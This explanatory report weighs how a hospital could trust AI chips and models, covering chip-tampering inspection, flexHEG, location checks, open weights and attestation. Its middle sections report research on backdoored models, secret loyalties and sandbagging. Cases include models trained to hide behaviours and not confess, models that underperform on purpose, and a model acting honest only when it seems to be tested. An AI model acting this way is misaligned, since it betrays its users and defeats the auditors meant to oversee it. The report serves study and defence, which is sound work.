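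Layouts are harder to publish than logic because they contain the factory's cell designs, which factories usually share only under confidentiality agreements. Firmware is easier to check. If the maker publishes the source code, a customer can often build the firmware and compare the result with the official file. But the customer relies on the chip to report which file it loaded, and an altered chip could report the official file while running another.

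An open design cannot show that a particular chip has no back door, because the factory may have added a few circuits that are not in the published files. Testing the finished chip helps only a little, because a back door can stay inactive until it receives a rare signal that testers are unlikely to send.

### Comparing chips with their designs

A customer can also take a chip apart and inspect it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tried this on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which engineers label in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean smaller, denser circuits. Thorben Moos, a member of the team, had designed the chips and had both the design files and the finished chips.

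Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Moos made ten changes to each file, and colleagues who didn't know where the changes were then had to find the mismatches between the chips and the files. Some changes made it look as though the factory had put a working cell where the design had only filler, and others as though it had replaced one working cell with another.

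The searchers ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed its lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with a reference image of the same type. The slides in which Puschner and colleagues presented the results give these figures:

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
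| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough to check by hand. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The team blamed dust and noisy images, and hoped a clean room and a better microscope would solve the problem.

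In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same photographs and found that better images would not be enough. Their improved method, which compares the positions of tiny vertical connections inside each cell, caught all the original changes, but those had been fairly easy to see. In all four generations, the factory's catalogue included cells that do different jobs but look nearly or exactly the same. Five such pairs in the 28 nm catalogue had identical patterns. Most of the look-alikes are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it.

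Dorschel and colleagues replaced two cells with their opposites in a 28 nm layout of Ibex, an open-source processor design. The altered processor would treat every program as if it had the highest level of permission, so any program could read its secret keys. They did not manufacture the altered chip, and an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a more elaborate change that took effect only when triggered.

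Today's AI chips have far smaller features than any chip in these experiments. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 with a process it counts in the 5 nm family. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as circuits shrink. On their scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between cells with different functions was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.5 at 28 nm. This trend gives no reason for optimism, but it relies on one 28 nm catalogue, so it can't show how bad the problem is at 5 nm.

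Large chips also take a long time to inspect. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same speed would need about three and a half years to cover it. The H100's smaller circuits would also require sharper images. A laboratory could divide the work among many microscopes, but hospitals could not afford to do this themselves.

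Designers can make the check easier by barring the look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues did this in their 28 nm design, the chip grew by only 0.013%. A factory could still insert a barred cell, but it would look different from the cell it replaced, and the photographs would show the change. This defence only works against swapped cells. A factory that controlled the whole process could instead change the chemistry of individual transistors, which ordinary photographs don't reveal.

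Photographing a chip this way also destroys it, so an inspector can only check a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in a thousand. If the factory has altered *n* devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With 1,000 altered devices, the chance is 63%. If the factory alters only the 200 chips it is sending to one hospital network, the chance is 18%. Even when the sample includes an altered chip, the inspector can detect the change only if it is visible in the photographs.

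Aarne and Petrie propose assigning chips to customers at random. A factory that wanted to spy on one hospital network could not tell which chips the network would receive, so it would have to alter a large share of all production to be fairly sure of reaching it. Inspecting a sample of chips would then probably reveal the tampering.

All these experiments assume that the design has no back door and that any tampering happens in the factory or in transport. If Nvidia put a back door in the design, the chip would still match the layout. A hospital that distrusts Nvidia therefore needs independent reviewers to examine the design, as well as photographs of the chips to check that they match it.

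### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Data-centre hardware now uses two open designs for *roots of trust*, small components that hold secret keys and check a computer's firmware before it runs. Google launched OpenTitan with lowRISC, a British non-profit, in 2019, and the Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton began producing it as a separate chip in 2025. OpenTitan's processor is Ibex, the design that Dorschel and colleagues attacked. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra, a block that chip designers build into their own processors. It records which firmware a processor loaded and signs the record. This is a basis for remote attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report of which software it is running.

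Petrie and Aarne explain that small components are the natural place to start because they are simpler than an AI chip, they don't have to be fast, and their makers can publish the designs without giving away trade secrets. Inspectors could also photograph one in days, while an AI chip would take years.

A root of trust can show that a server is running the firmware somebody signed, but not that the firmware is trustworthy. If Nvidia signed firmware that copied patients' notes, it would still pass a perfect root of trust's check. A root of trust also can't check the circuits of the AI chip beside it. Nvidia helped to found Caliptra, but its own chips remain closed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) urges companies to open more of their existing components, such as Nvidia's privileged processor. Opening that processor would help a worried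 customer more than another open root of trust would, because a back door there would do the most harm.

Customers who can't check a factory can also rely on several factories at once. Petrie and Aarne suggest having different manufacturers make the same security processor, then running the same instructions on each and comparing the results. With three processors, two can outvote an altered one, so at least two factories would have to make the same secret change for a back door to go unnoticed. With only two processors, either manufacturer could shut the machine down by making its processor disagree.

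### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A root of trust checks how a computer starts. In reports for ARIA, a British government research agency, Petrie and colleagues propose a component that would also check what an AI chip does after it starts. They call the design a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG.

The AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, a small open-source chip. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check them against a rule and sign a statement of the result. For example, it could certify that training a model had taken less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would erase the keys used for signing. The owner could also have the sensors blow tiny fuses and ruin the chip.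 Petrie and colleagues want this self-destruct system to be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely.

The owner could use the guarantee processor to prove that a promise was kept or to enforce it. Suppose the hospital's supplier promises to run only the version of its model that an auditor has examined. The processor could just give the hospital signed evidence of which version ran, or it could stop the chips from running any other version.

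The reports concentrate on agreements between states, but one of their ideas would suit the hospital. A developer could send its best model, encrypted, to flexHEG chips that the customer controls. The chips would run the model but never release its weights. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could give another state private access in this way and be unable to revoke it. This would be *foreclosure*, which removes the ability to break a promise instead of penalising a breach. The supplier could neither read the hospital's prompts nor cut off the model. But it could still have trained the model to favour certain drugs, and the hospital would find this harder to detect than with an open-weight model because it couldn't examine the weights.

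Engineers will need to update the guarantee processor's firmware to fix faults, but whoever can change the firmware can change the processor's rules and so undo the guarantee. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if enough parties sign it, say three out of five. A supplier could give its customers and a regulator enough of the signing keys that it could not change the rules alone.

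Enforcement creates a larger risk. An owner who disliked a new rule could refuse to install the update, so Petrie and Aarne consider making chips stop unless they receive a fresh licence every few months. Whoever issued the licences could then shut down every chip by withholding them. A fallback mode that nobody could revoke would limit the damage, but if it had a security flaw, nobody could force a repair. Aarne and Petrie think rival blocs could safely build protective enclosures for each other's chips, but not guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licence system could let one bloc restrict the other's chips. A supplier that wants to reassure its customers would do better to offer the version that produces proofs but doesn't enforce rules, since it needs no licences.

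In April 2025, the parts of a flexHEG were at very different stages:

| Part | What existed | Petrie and Aarne's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering | Seals and cameras from nuclear inspections | 1–3 years to adapt to AI chips |
| Enclosure that reacts to tampering | Four devices with the top security certificate, for small encryption chips | No date |
| Guarantee processor | Open roots of trust to build on; a prototype that measures a chip's power use | 10–40 person-years of design |
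| Whole system added to existing chips | Proposal only | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Whole system built into new chips | Proposal only | 3.7–7.9 years until older chips drop out of frontier work |

The last estimate combines one to four years for chipmakers to change their designs with 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old. This period starts when a manufacturer begins serious work on the change. If Nvidia began now, the process would end between 2030 and 2034, although Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

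These are rough guesses by people who favour the idea, and the engineering could take longer. The certified enclosures protect chips that give off little heat, but an AI chip needs heavy cooling. Researchers also once broke an older IBM device of this type. Ansari says nobody has published how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor, and that a single processor is also a single point of failure. An alternative design would scatter thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the chip, leaving no single part to disable. By Ansari's figures, 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but each would also be an off-switch inside the customer's chip.

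### China and the H20

The H20 is a weaker AI chip that Nvidia designed to sell to China under American export controls. The US government blocked those sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain what the regulator called serious security problems in the H20. It noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

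Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post entitled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that hackers could exploit a back door, and cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government access to its users' messages. A researcher soon found a flaw in that chip. After Reber's post, an account linked to Chinese state television called Nvidia's H20 chip unsafe, officials discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it.

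Neither the Chinese government nor Nvidia published technical evidence. The government had another reason to discredit the chip, since it wants companies to buy from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. Nvidia's denial was weak evidence because the company had reason to deny a back door whether or not one existed, and the chip's closed design left customers little chance of finding one.

Nvidia could not have settled the dispute quickly, even by publishing the H20's design. Publication would have revealed trade secrets, and Chinese reviewers would still have had to show that the delivered chips matched the design. The regulator could easily raise a suspicion that was nearly impossible for Nvidia to disprove.

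### Location checks on exported chips

The lawmakers' main proposal is the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, which aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require that exported chips carry a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections of data centres, statements by companies, and signals that a chip sends when it comes online.

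In mid-November 2026 the bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills. These probably include the Chip Security Act. His was the last approval they needed to join the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Neither house had voted on the defence bill by 4 December.

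A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a trusted server sends a chip a random number and receives a signed reply ten milliseconds later, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

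The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. A tool Nvidia announced in December 2025 supports Foster's account. The tool, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

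Supporters of location checks have a good point, because export controls apply at the moment of sale and an exporter often cannot tell where a chip goes afterwards. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, which suggests that they lacked a better method. If a thousand chips sold to a data centre in Malaysia stopped responding to location checks, or responded too slowly, investigators would know which sale to look into first.

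The milder options in the bill would catch fewer smugglers. A company willing to smuggle chips is also willing to sign a false statement. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An operator that knew the date could move chips in or out before the inspectors arrived. Location signals are harder to fake, but a smuggler could keep the chips offline. The surest remedy would be for chips to stop working unless they regularly proved their location. Petrie and colleagues list such location restrictions among the uses of a flexHEG.

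At that point the check becomes an off-switch that someone other than the owner controls, which is the most serious kind of privileged access. A hospital in Brazil that had broken no law could lose its AI service because of a faulty server, a stolen key or a decision in Washington. Even a check that only reported the chip's location could worry the hospital if the firmware were closed, because the hospital couldn't tell what else the signal contained or what a later update might add. Chinese regulators cited the American proposals as a reason to distrust the H20 before Congress had passed any of them, and an actual requirement would give other countries' regulators the same argument.

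Reber objects to comparing a chip's kill switch with the feature that lets people find a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to turn that feature on. Customers also choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence. That choice matters to them, but a smuggler would not turn on a tool that reported the chips' location, so an optional check does little to stop smuggling.

A narrower design could serve both purposes fairly well. The part that answers location requests could be small and open, like a root of trust, and send replies that the customer can read and record. It would be unable to stop the chip, and a chip that failed to answer would prompt an inspection instead of a shutdown. Some smuggled chips would keep running until inspectors found them. The hospital would reveal only its approximate location, which the chip's exporter should already have on file.

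## Can open weights show that a model serves only its customer?

Suppose the hospital network accepts the risk that somebody altered its chips, and downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's best open-weight model, onto its own servers. Moonshot can't change that copy, and patients' notes never reach Moonshot. But the network still needs to know what Moonshot trained the model to do.

### What the supplier gives up

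Publishing weights is a form of foreclosure. The maker can't read prompts on customers' machines, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that nobody can recall a model after its release. For the released version, this rules out spying and cutting off service, two of the four kinds of exploitation. It also makes competing with the customer harder, because the supplier can't learn the hospital's business from prompts it never sees.

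The hospital can rule out spying only while it controls what the model can connect to. An agent that can send email could send out patient records if its maker had trained it to. To prevent this, the hospital can run the agent on machines that connect only to the systems the agent needs, and log every connection.

Unlike a bond, a release also protects customers from the supplier's home government. In June, a US government order cut off customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the Chinese government ordered Zhipu to withdraw GLM-5.2, Zhipu could close its download page, but the copies hospitals had already downloaded would keep working.

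The supplier still controls the next version. A hospital can run GLM-5.2 for as long as it likes, but medical guidance will change and attackers will find new ways to fool an old model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, but this does not oblige it to publish the next model's weights. Intel's customers had a similar problem when AMD could make the chips it had licensed from Intel but not the 386. The hospital is better off than Intel's customers were, as long as several companies publish strong models and it can switch between them.

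### Back doors and secret loyalties

Programmers can read open-source software line by line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote, and no single number means "recommend this drug". The hospital's engineers could not tell from reading the file whether the model favours one manufacturer. They can't rebuild the model and compare the result, as they might with firmware, because training it again would cost far more than a hospital can spend and would produce different numbers. Makers also often keep their training data and methods private. Sawers (2026), in *Trojan force*, describes a report in which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, warns that organisations building on open-weight models have little or no control over how the makers trained them.

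When a model with a back door meets a particular trigger, it does something its maker chose in advance. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), by Joe Kwon, Tom Davidson and eight colleagues, defines a broader danger. A model has a *secret loyalty* when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without telling its operators, users or auditors. Kwon and colleagues call that actor the *principal*, which could be a state, a company or one of its executives.

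They place such models on two scales. *Activation breadth* runs from acting only on a single password to constantly looking for opportunities, and *action space breadth* runs from one fixed act to whatever would serve the principal best. A narrow back door could make the hospital's agent approve any invoice that contained a certain phrase. A model with a broad loyalty to a drug company would need no such phrase, and might recommend the company's drug whenever the evidence was close but give balanced advice when the conversation looked like a test.

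*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains what the difference means for someone trying to find one:

| | Ordinary back door | Broad secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | When it meets a set trigger | When the situation offers a chance to help the principal |
| What it does | Something its maker specified | Whatever seems useful and safe at the time |
| What to look for | The trigger | Special treatment of one actor |
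| How many possibilities | Almost unlimited | A long but finite list of plausible principals |
| Cost of checking one possibility | Low: enter the trigger and look | High: many varied cases, with comparisons |

xAI's Grok 4, a deployed model, consulted the views of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, on political questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model knew who had made it. If so, the behaviour wasn't a secret loyalty under Kwon and colleagues' definition, which requires intent. Users who saw only the answers could not have told whether the behaviour was intended.

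IAPS judged in its report that AI models did not yet have the awareness and independence to scheme for a principal across many situations, but that they might soon. The hospital's more immediate worry is a model that cannot scheme this broadly but is still biased, such as one that always favours a particular manufacturer.

### Records and access rules

One way to look for a planted loyalty is to check the model's training data. IAPS recommends that developers keep auditable records of this data and its sources. There is some evidence that checking it works. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that outside testing mostly missed loyalties that researchers had planted. But when an AI monitor read samples of the training data, the examples it rated most suspicious included planted ones in every mixture tested.

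Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past this check, and Kwon and colleagues note that innocent-looking data can pass on a trait. A more basic problem for the hospital is that Moonshot, if it had planted a loyalty, would be unlikely to publish the evidence. Training records are therefore better at exposing someone who tampered with the data without the developer's knowledge. An auditor would have to watch the training to expose the developer itself.

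Rules on who can change a model have the same limitation. Kwon and colleagues argue that no one at a developer, including executives, should have automatic access to the training process. IAPS also proposes tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect disloyal staff. The IAPS table of likely attackers lists foreign states, insiders, terrorists and AI systems with goals of their own, but not the company that makes the model.

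These rules could still help a hospital that distrusts the company. If several people have to approve every change, a chief executive who wants to plant a loyalty in the model needs all of them to take part and keep quiet. Some might refuse because, according to IAPS, insiders who are caught face criminal prosecution. But the hospital would have to take the supplier's word that the rules exist.

### Testing the finished model

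Testers can also question a model and watch what it does. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then talked to each model and passed if any of its ten guesses about what the model was hiding was right.

The investigator passed in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best extra tool, in which another AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue. For the models that were hardest to audit, the average pass rate across all the tools was only 22%.

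Some tools worked far better on particular behaviours. One kind of model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this bias. When a tool made these models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

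Ten guesses is generous, since a real auditor would not know which one was right. Sheshadri and colleagues also think narrow, deliberately added behaviours like theirs may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

A supplier might instead make a model do worse work for some customers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that underperform on purpose. A small team had 160 working hours to examine five models, two of which were underperforming. It identified one, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three others. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, it found the one it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than random guessing would get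 on average.

The extra training gave the most useful result. A single correct worked example restored the full performance of every underperforming model, although some honest models improved too. AISI notes that outside testers don't always have the access this method needs. With open weights, the hospital would have that access, and it could use the method without knowing whether the model had been underperforming.

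Open weights also let researchers study a model's internal workings, an approach called *interpretability*. A scanner from Microsoft looks for back doors by getting a model to reproduce fragments of what it memorised in training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output back door and none of 13 clean models.

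Other back doors are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the trigger. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every back door its designers planted in small models, but it also flagged two of six clean models until a correction removed those false alarms. The method needs clean models for comparison, and nobody can give the hospital a copy of Kimi known to be clean.

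Model size is a further obstacle. The largest model in the Microsoft results had 14 billion parameters, and the best open-weight models are far bigger. IARPA's researchers found that searching the weights for anomalies became less effective as models grew. Reconstructing the trigger worked better but took much more computing, and removing a back door without damaging the model remains unsolved. Interpretability tools did not reliably help with AuditBench's wider range of hidden behaviours either. They raised the investigator's average success from 40% to 47% on the easiest models, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models more thoroughly trained not to disclose those behaviours.

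A hospital that wants to check whether a model secretly favours a company can start by listing the companies it might favour. It could give the model a thousand pairs of cases that differ only in which company makes the drug, and count how often the advice changes. Using real past cases would make it harder for the model to recognise the test and behave differently.

The hospital can calculate how much a clean audit should raise its confidence that its model is honest. Suppose it starts out 85% sure, below the 90% it needs with its original figures. If the audit detects 35.5% of loyalties and never flags an honest model, a clean result raises the hospital's confidence to 89.8%, just short of the threshold. With a detection rate of 58%, a clean result would raise it to 93%, and with a rate of 22%, to only 88%.

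Running the model locally may help more than the audit. The hospital could lose 90 when every kind of exploitation was possible. If only steering remained possible and the hospital would lose 30 from it, the hospital would need to be only 75% sure that the model serves no one else.

Open weights also make it riskier for the maker to plant hidden behavior in a model. Every customer downloads the same file, so a back door meant to steer one hospital would be in everyone's copy, even if it responded only to that hospital's name. Any suspicious researcher could look for it. The company can't take the file back, so a researcher with better tools in 2030 could still find what it hid in 2026. The chance of detection therefore keeps growing after the sale.

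How much it grows depends on how good the testers are. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that secret loyalties could be very hard to detect if a developer has a large technological lead over its overseers. A dominant supplier may have such a lead.

### Buying from several suppliers

The hospital can also compare models from different makers. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, loyalties planted at different companies are unlikely to match, so one model can help check another. If Kimi recommends one manufacturer's drug far more often than Amazon's Ergo does on the same cases, a pharmacist can investigate. Kwon and colleagues advise governments to buy AI from several suppliers, and to get their testing tools from someone other than the supplier they are testing.

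The comparison works less well if the models aren't independent. American companies accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models, and the White House made the same accusation in an April 2026 memorandum. Models that learned from one another may share a bias, which comparing them would not reveal. Two Chinese companies also answer to the same government, as two American ones do, so the hospital should pick suppliers from different countries. Running two models on every case would be expensive, but the hospital could compare them on a sample.

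### What the tests of Chinese models found

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which makes official evaluations of them especially useful to customers outside China. The main American evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, studied models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task, and gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers to politically sensitive questions. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner reports that the consultancy Booz Allen found Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user seemed to be an American government employee.

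| Finding | What it demonstrates | An explanation without a plot |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys hijackers' instructions more often | Anyone, not just China, could misuse the hospital's agents | Weaker safety training |
| Complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models | Users can easily get past its safeguards | Weaker safety training |
| Repeats the Chinese government's line more often | A political bias | Censored training data, or compliance with censorship |
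| Writes less secure code for American officials | Behaviour that depends on who the user is | An unintended association learned in training |

The difference in code quality comes closest to a secret loyalty, because it harms a particular group of users. Without knowing how the developers trained the models, we can't tell whether anybody intended it.

Even an unmistakable back door would not show who put it there. According to IAPS, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted one in DeepSeek's R1 model from outside the company in 2025. IARPA's researchers also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that appear by accident during training and can later be triggered by an attacker.

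Researchers have shown that a model can hide harmful behaviour and keep it through safety training, and a 2017 law requires Chinese companies to support state intelligence work on request. But none of these findings shows that the Chinese government has planted a loyalty in a published model. The Washington Examiner piece, which is strongly critical of China, accepts that the research doesn't prove deliberate back doors.

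A defence ministry could reasonably refuse Chinese models because of the mere possibility of betrayal, which could be catastrophic in wartime. The hospital has less at stake, so it could use one on an isolated server to draft letters, and check any drug advice it gives against another model.

Other official evaluations have measured what models can do more than whether they serve their customers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered hacking skills. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A government can use these results to judge how dangerous a model might be if misused, but not whether it would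 give a Brazilian hospital honest advice.

### What openness costs the supplier

A company that publishes its weights lets competitors sell the same model without having paid to train it. This lowers its profits, so it has less future business to lose in a scandal. Suppose competition from other hosts cuts the supplier's yearly profit from 10 to 2. Its future business is then worth 18 instead of 90, so it would come out ahead by covertly steering drug choices for a gain of 20, even if it were certain to be exposed. Publishing weights rules out spying and cut-offs, but it can strengthen the supplier's incentive to steer customers' choices covertly.

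The lost profit also affects which companies are willing to publish their weights. A company that is behind can win new customers by publishing, but a dominant supplier would give away the lead that makes it dominant. Customers are therefore least likely to get open weights from the dominant supplier, whose promises matter most to them.

Publishing the weights also removes the supplier's control over misuse, since anyone who has them can strip out the safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in offensive cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It has since found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Hospitals are among the likely victims of any resulting attacks, so a hospital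 that benefits from open weights may also be harmed by them.

A supplier could limit both drawbacks by publishing each model only after others had released something as good. The company would give up little, and criminals would gain little they couldn't already get. A hospital using the newest hosted version could then fall back on the published model if the supplier cut it off, and it would know how that model behaves because it had used it a year earlier. The Washington Examiner piece suggests another compromise, in which the United States would guarantee trusted partners lasting access, security evaluations and, where appropriate, local deployment. That would keep the weights from criminals, but the hospital would have to trust the guarantee.

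### When the government is the tester

Most customers can't audit a model themselves, and governments are the obvious candidates to do it for them. In *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman object that a government that tests models for loyalty could also demand loyalty to itself. They expect American agencies to look hard for models that favour China or an AI company, but see no reason why the executive branch would look for models that favour it.

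The executive branch also has many ways to pressure AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, controls export licences for chips, and other agencies enforce competition law. NIST reports that CAISI will help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate models before federal agencies buy them. A company that wants the sale might adjust its model to suit CAISI without being asked.

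Dillingham and colleagues cite the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. Two courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked the right to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The case shows that officials will pressure companies that carry information, but not that they would secretly alter a model.

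The authors want Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps within Congress's Government Accountability Office. It would test the models that officials use and publish its results where possible. They think companies might welcome it, because a company pressed to plant a loyalty could truthfully reply that the evaluator would catch it. Given the detection rates in AuditBench, that reply would be an exaggeration, but an official who faced even a one-in-three chance of exposure in a report to Congress might decide not to ask.

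An evaluator that answers to Congress would do less to protect the hospital in Brazil, because Congress and the president might both be happy for American models to favour American interests. CAISI studied DeepSeek under a plan that calls for federal evaluation of foreign AI systems, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Foreign customers would want someone to test American models as rigorously.

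Open weights let outsiders examine a model without anyone's permission. A Brazilian university could examine Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo and publish what it found, and researchers in rival countries could check its work. To examine Claude or GPT-6 Astra as closely, the university would need access that Anthropic or OpenAI can refuse and that the US government may be able to block.

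## Can outside inspectors vouch for a service that is still running?

A hospital that downloads a model can test the same file for years, but most customers rent a service that its supplier may change every week. An inspector may approve a version on Monday that is no longer running by Friday. A certificate is therefore worth little unless it also covers later changes or lapses when they happen.

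### How a computer proves what it is running

*Confidential computing* is a way to run software on someone else's computer without letting the owner see inside. The processor sets aside a protected area, encrypts what that area writes to memory, and blocks access even by the owner's administrators. Nvidia's H100 has a version of this. Customers also need to know that the distant machine is protected, and remote attestation lets them check.

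The chipmaker puts a secret key in each chip during manufacture and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, the chip computes a *hash* of each piece of software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The customer's computer then sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints, so the operator can't replay an old report. The customer's computer checks the signature against the certificate and the fingerprints against a list of approved software. If both checks pass, it sends its data, encrypted so that nothing outside the protected area can read it.

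A fingerprint is no use unless somebody has examined the software it belongs to. Apple tried to solve this problem with Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle itself. A request goes through these steps:

1. Apple records the fingerprint of each release of its server software in a public log. It can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without leaving evidence.
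2. The phone receives certificates and signed fingerprints from a group of servers.
3. The phone checks that each certificate is valid and that each fingerprint is in the log, and ignores any server that fails.
4. The phone encrypts the request with the keys of the servers that passed. Apple's other machines pass it on but can't read it.
5. A server answers the request and deletes it. Each restart also wipes the key to the server's storage.

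A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the request doesn't identify the user, so if Apple or an intruder corrupted one server, they would have trouble sending a particular person's requests to it. Randomly assigning chips to hospitals offers the same protection.

Apple publishes each release within 90 days of logging it, along with the source code of some security-critical parts and tools for testing the software on a Mac. It pays up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. Phones would refuse to connect if Apple ran altered software without logging it. If Apple did log it, researchers could analyze it, though perhaps not until it had been running for three months.

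Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the server chips, issues the certificates and writes the iPhone software that does the checking. An outside observer monitors Apple as it photographs and seals the server hardware, but users have to trust that observer too. Attestation also protects against only some kinds of exploitation. It makes spying much harder, but Apple could still end the service, and a software fingerprint can't show whether a model gives honest advice.

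In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated some of these protections on Intel and AMD processors, and could make an unprotected machine look protected. The chipmakers replied that the protections were not designed to stop attackers with physical access, and that operators should keep their buildings secure. This answer is reasonable for a customer who fears hackers, but much less reassuring for one who fears the supplier, which may own the building.

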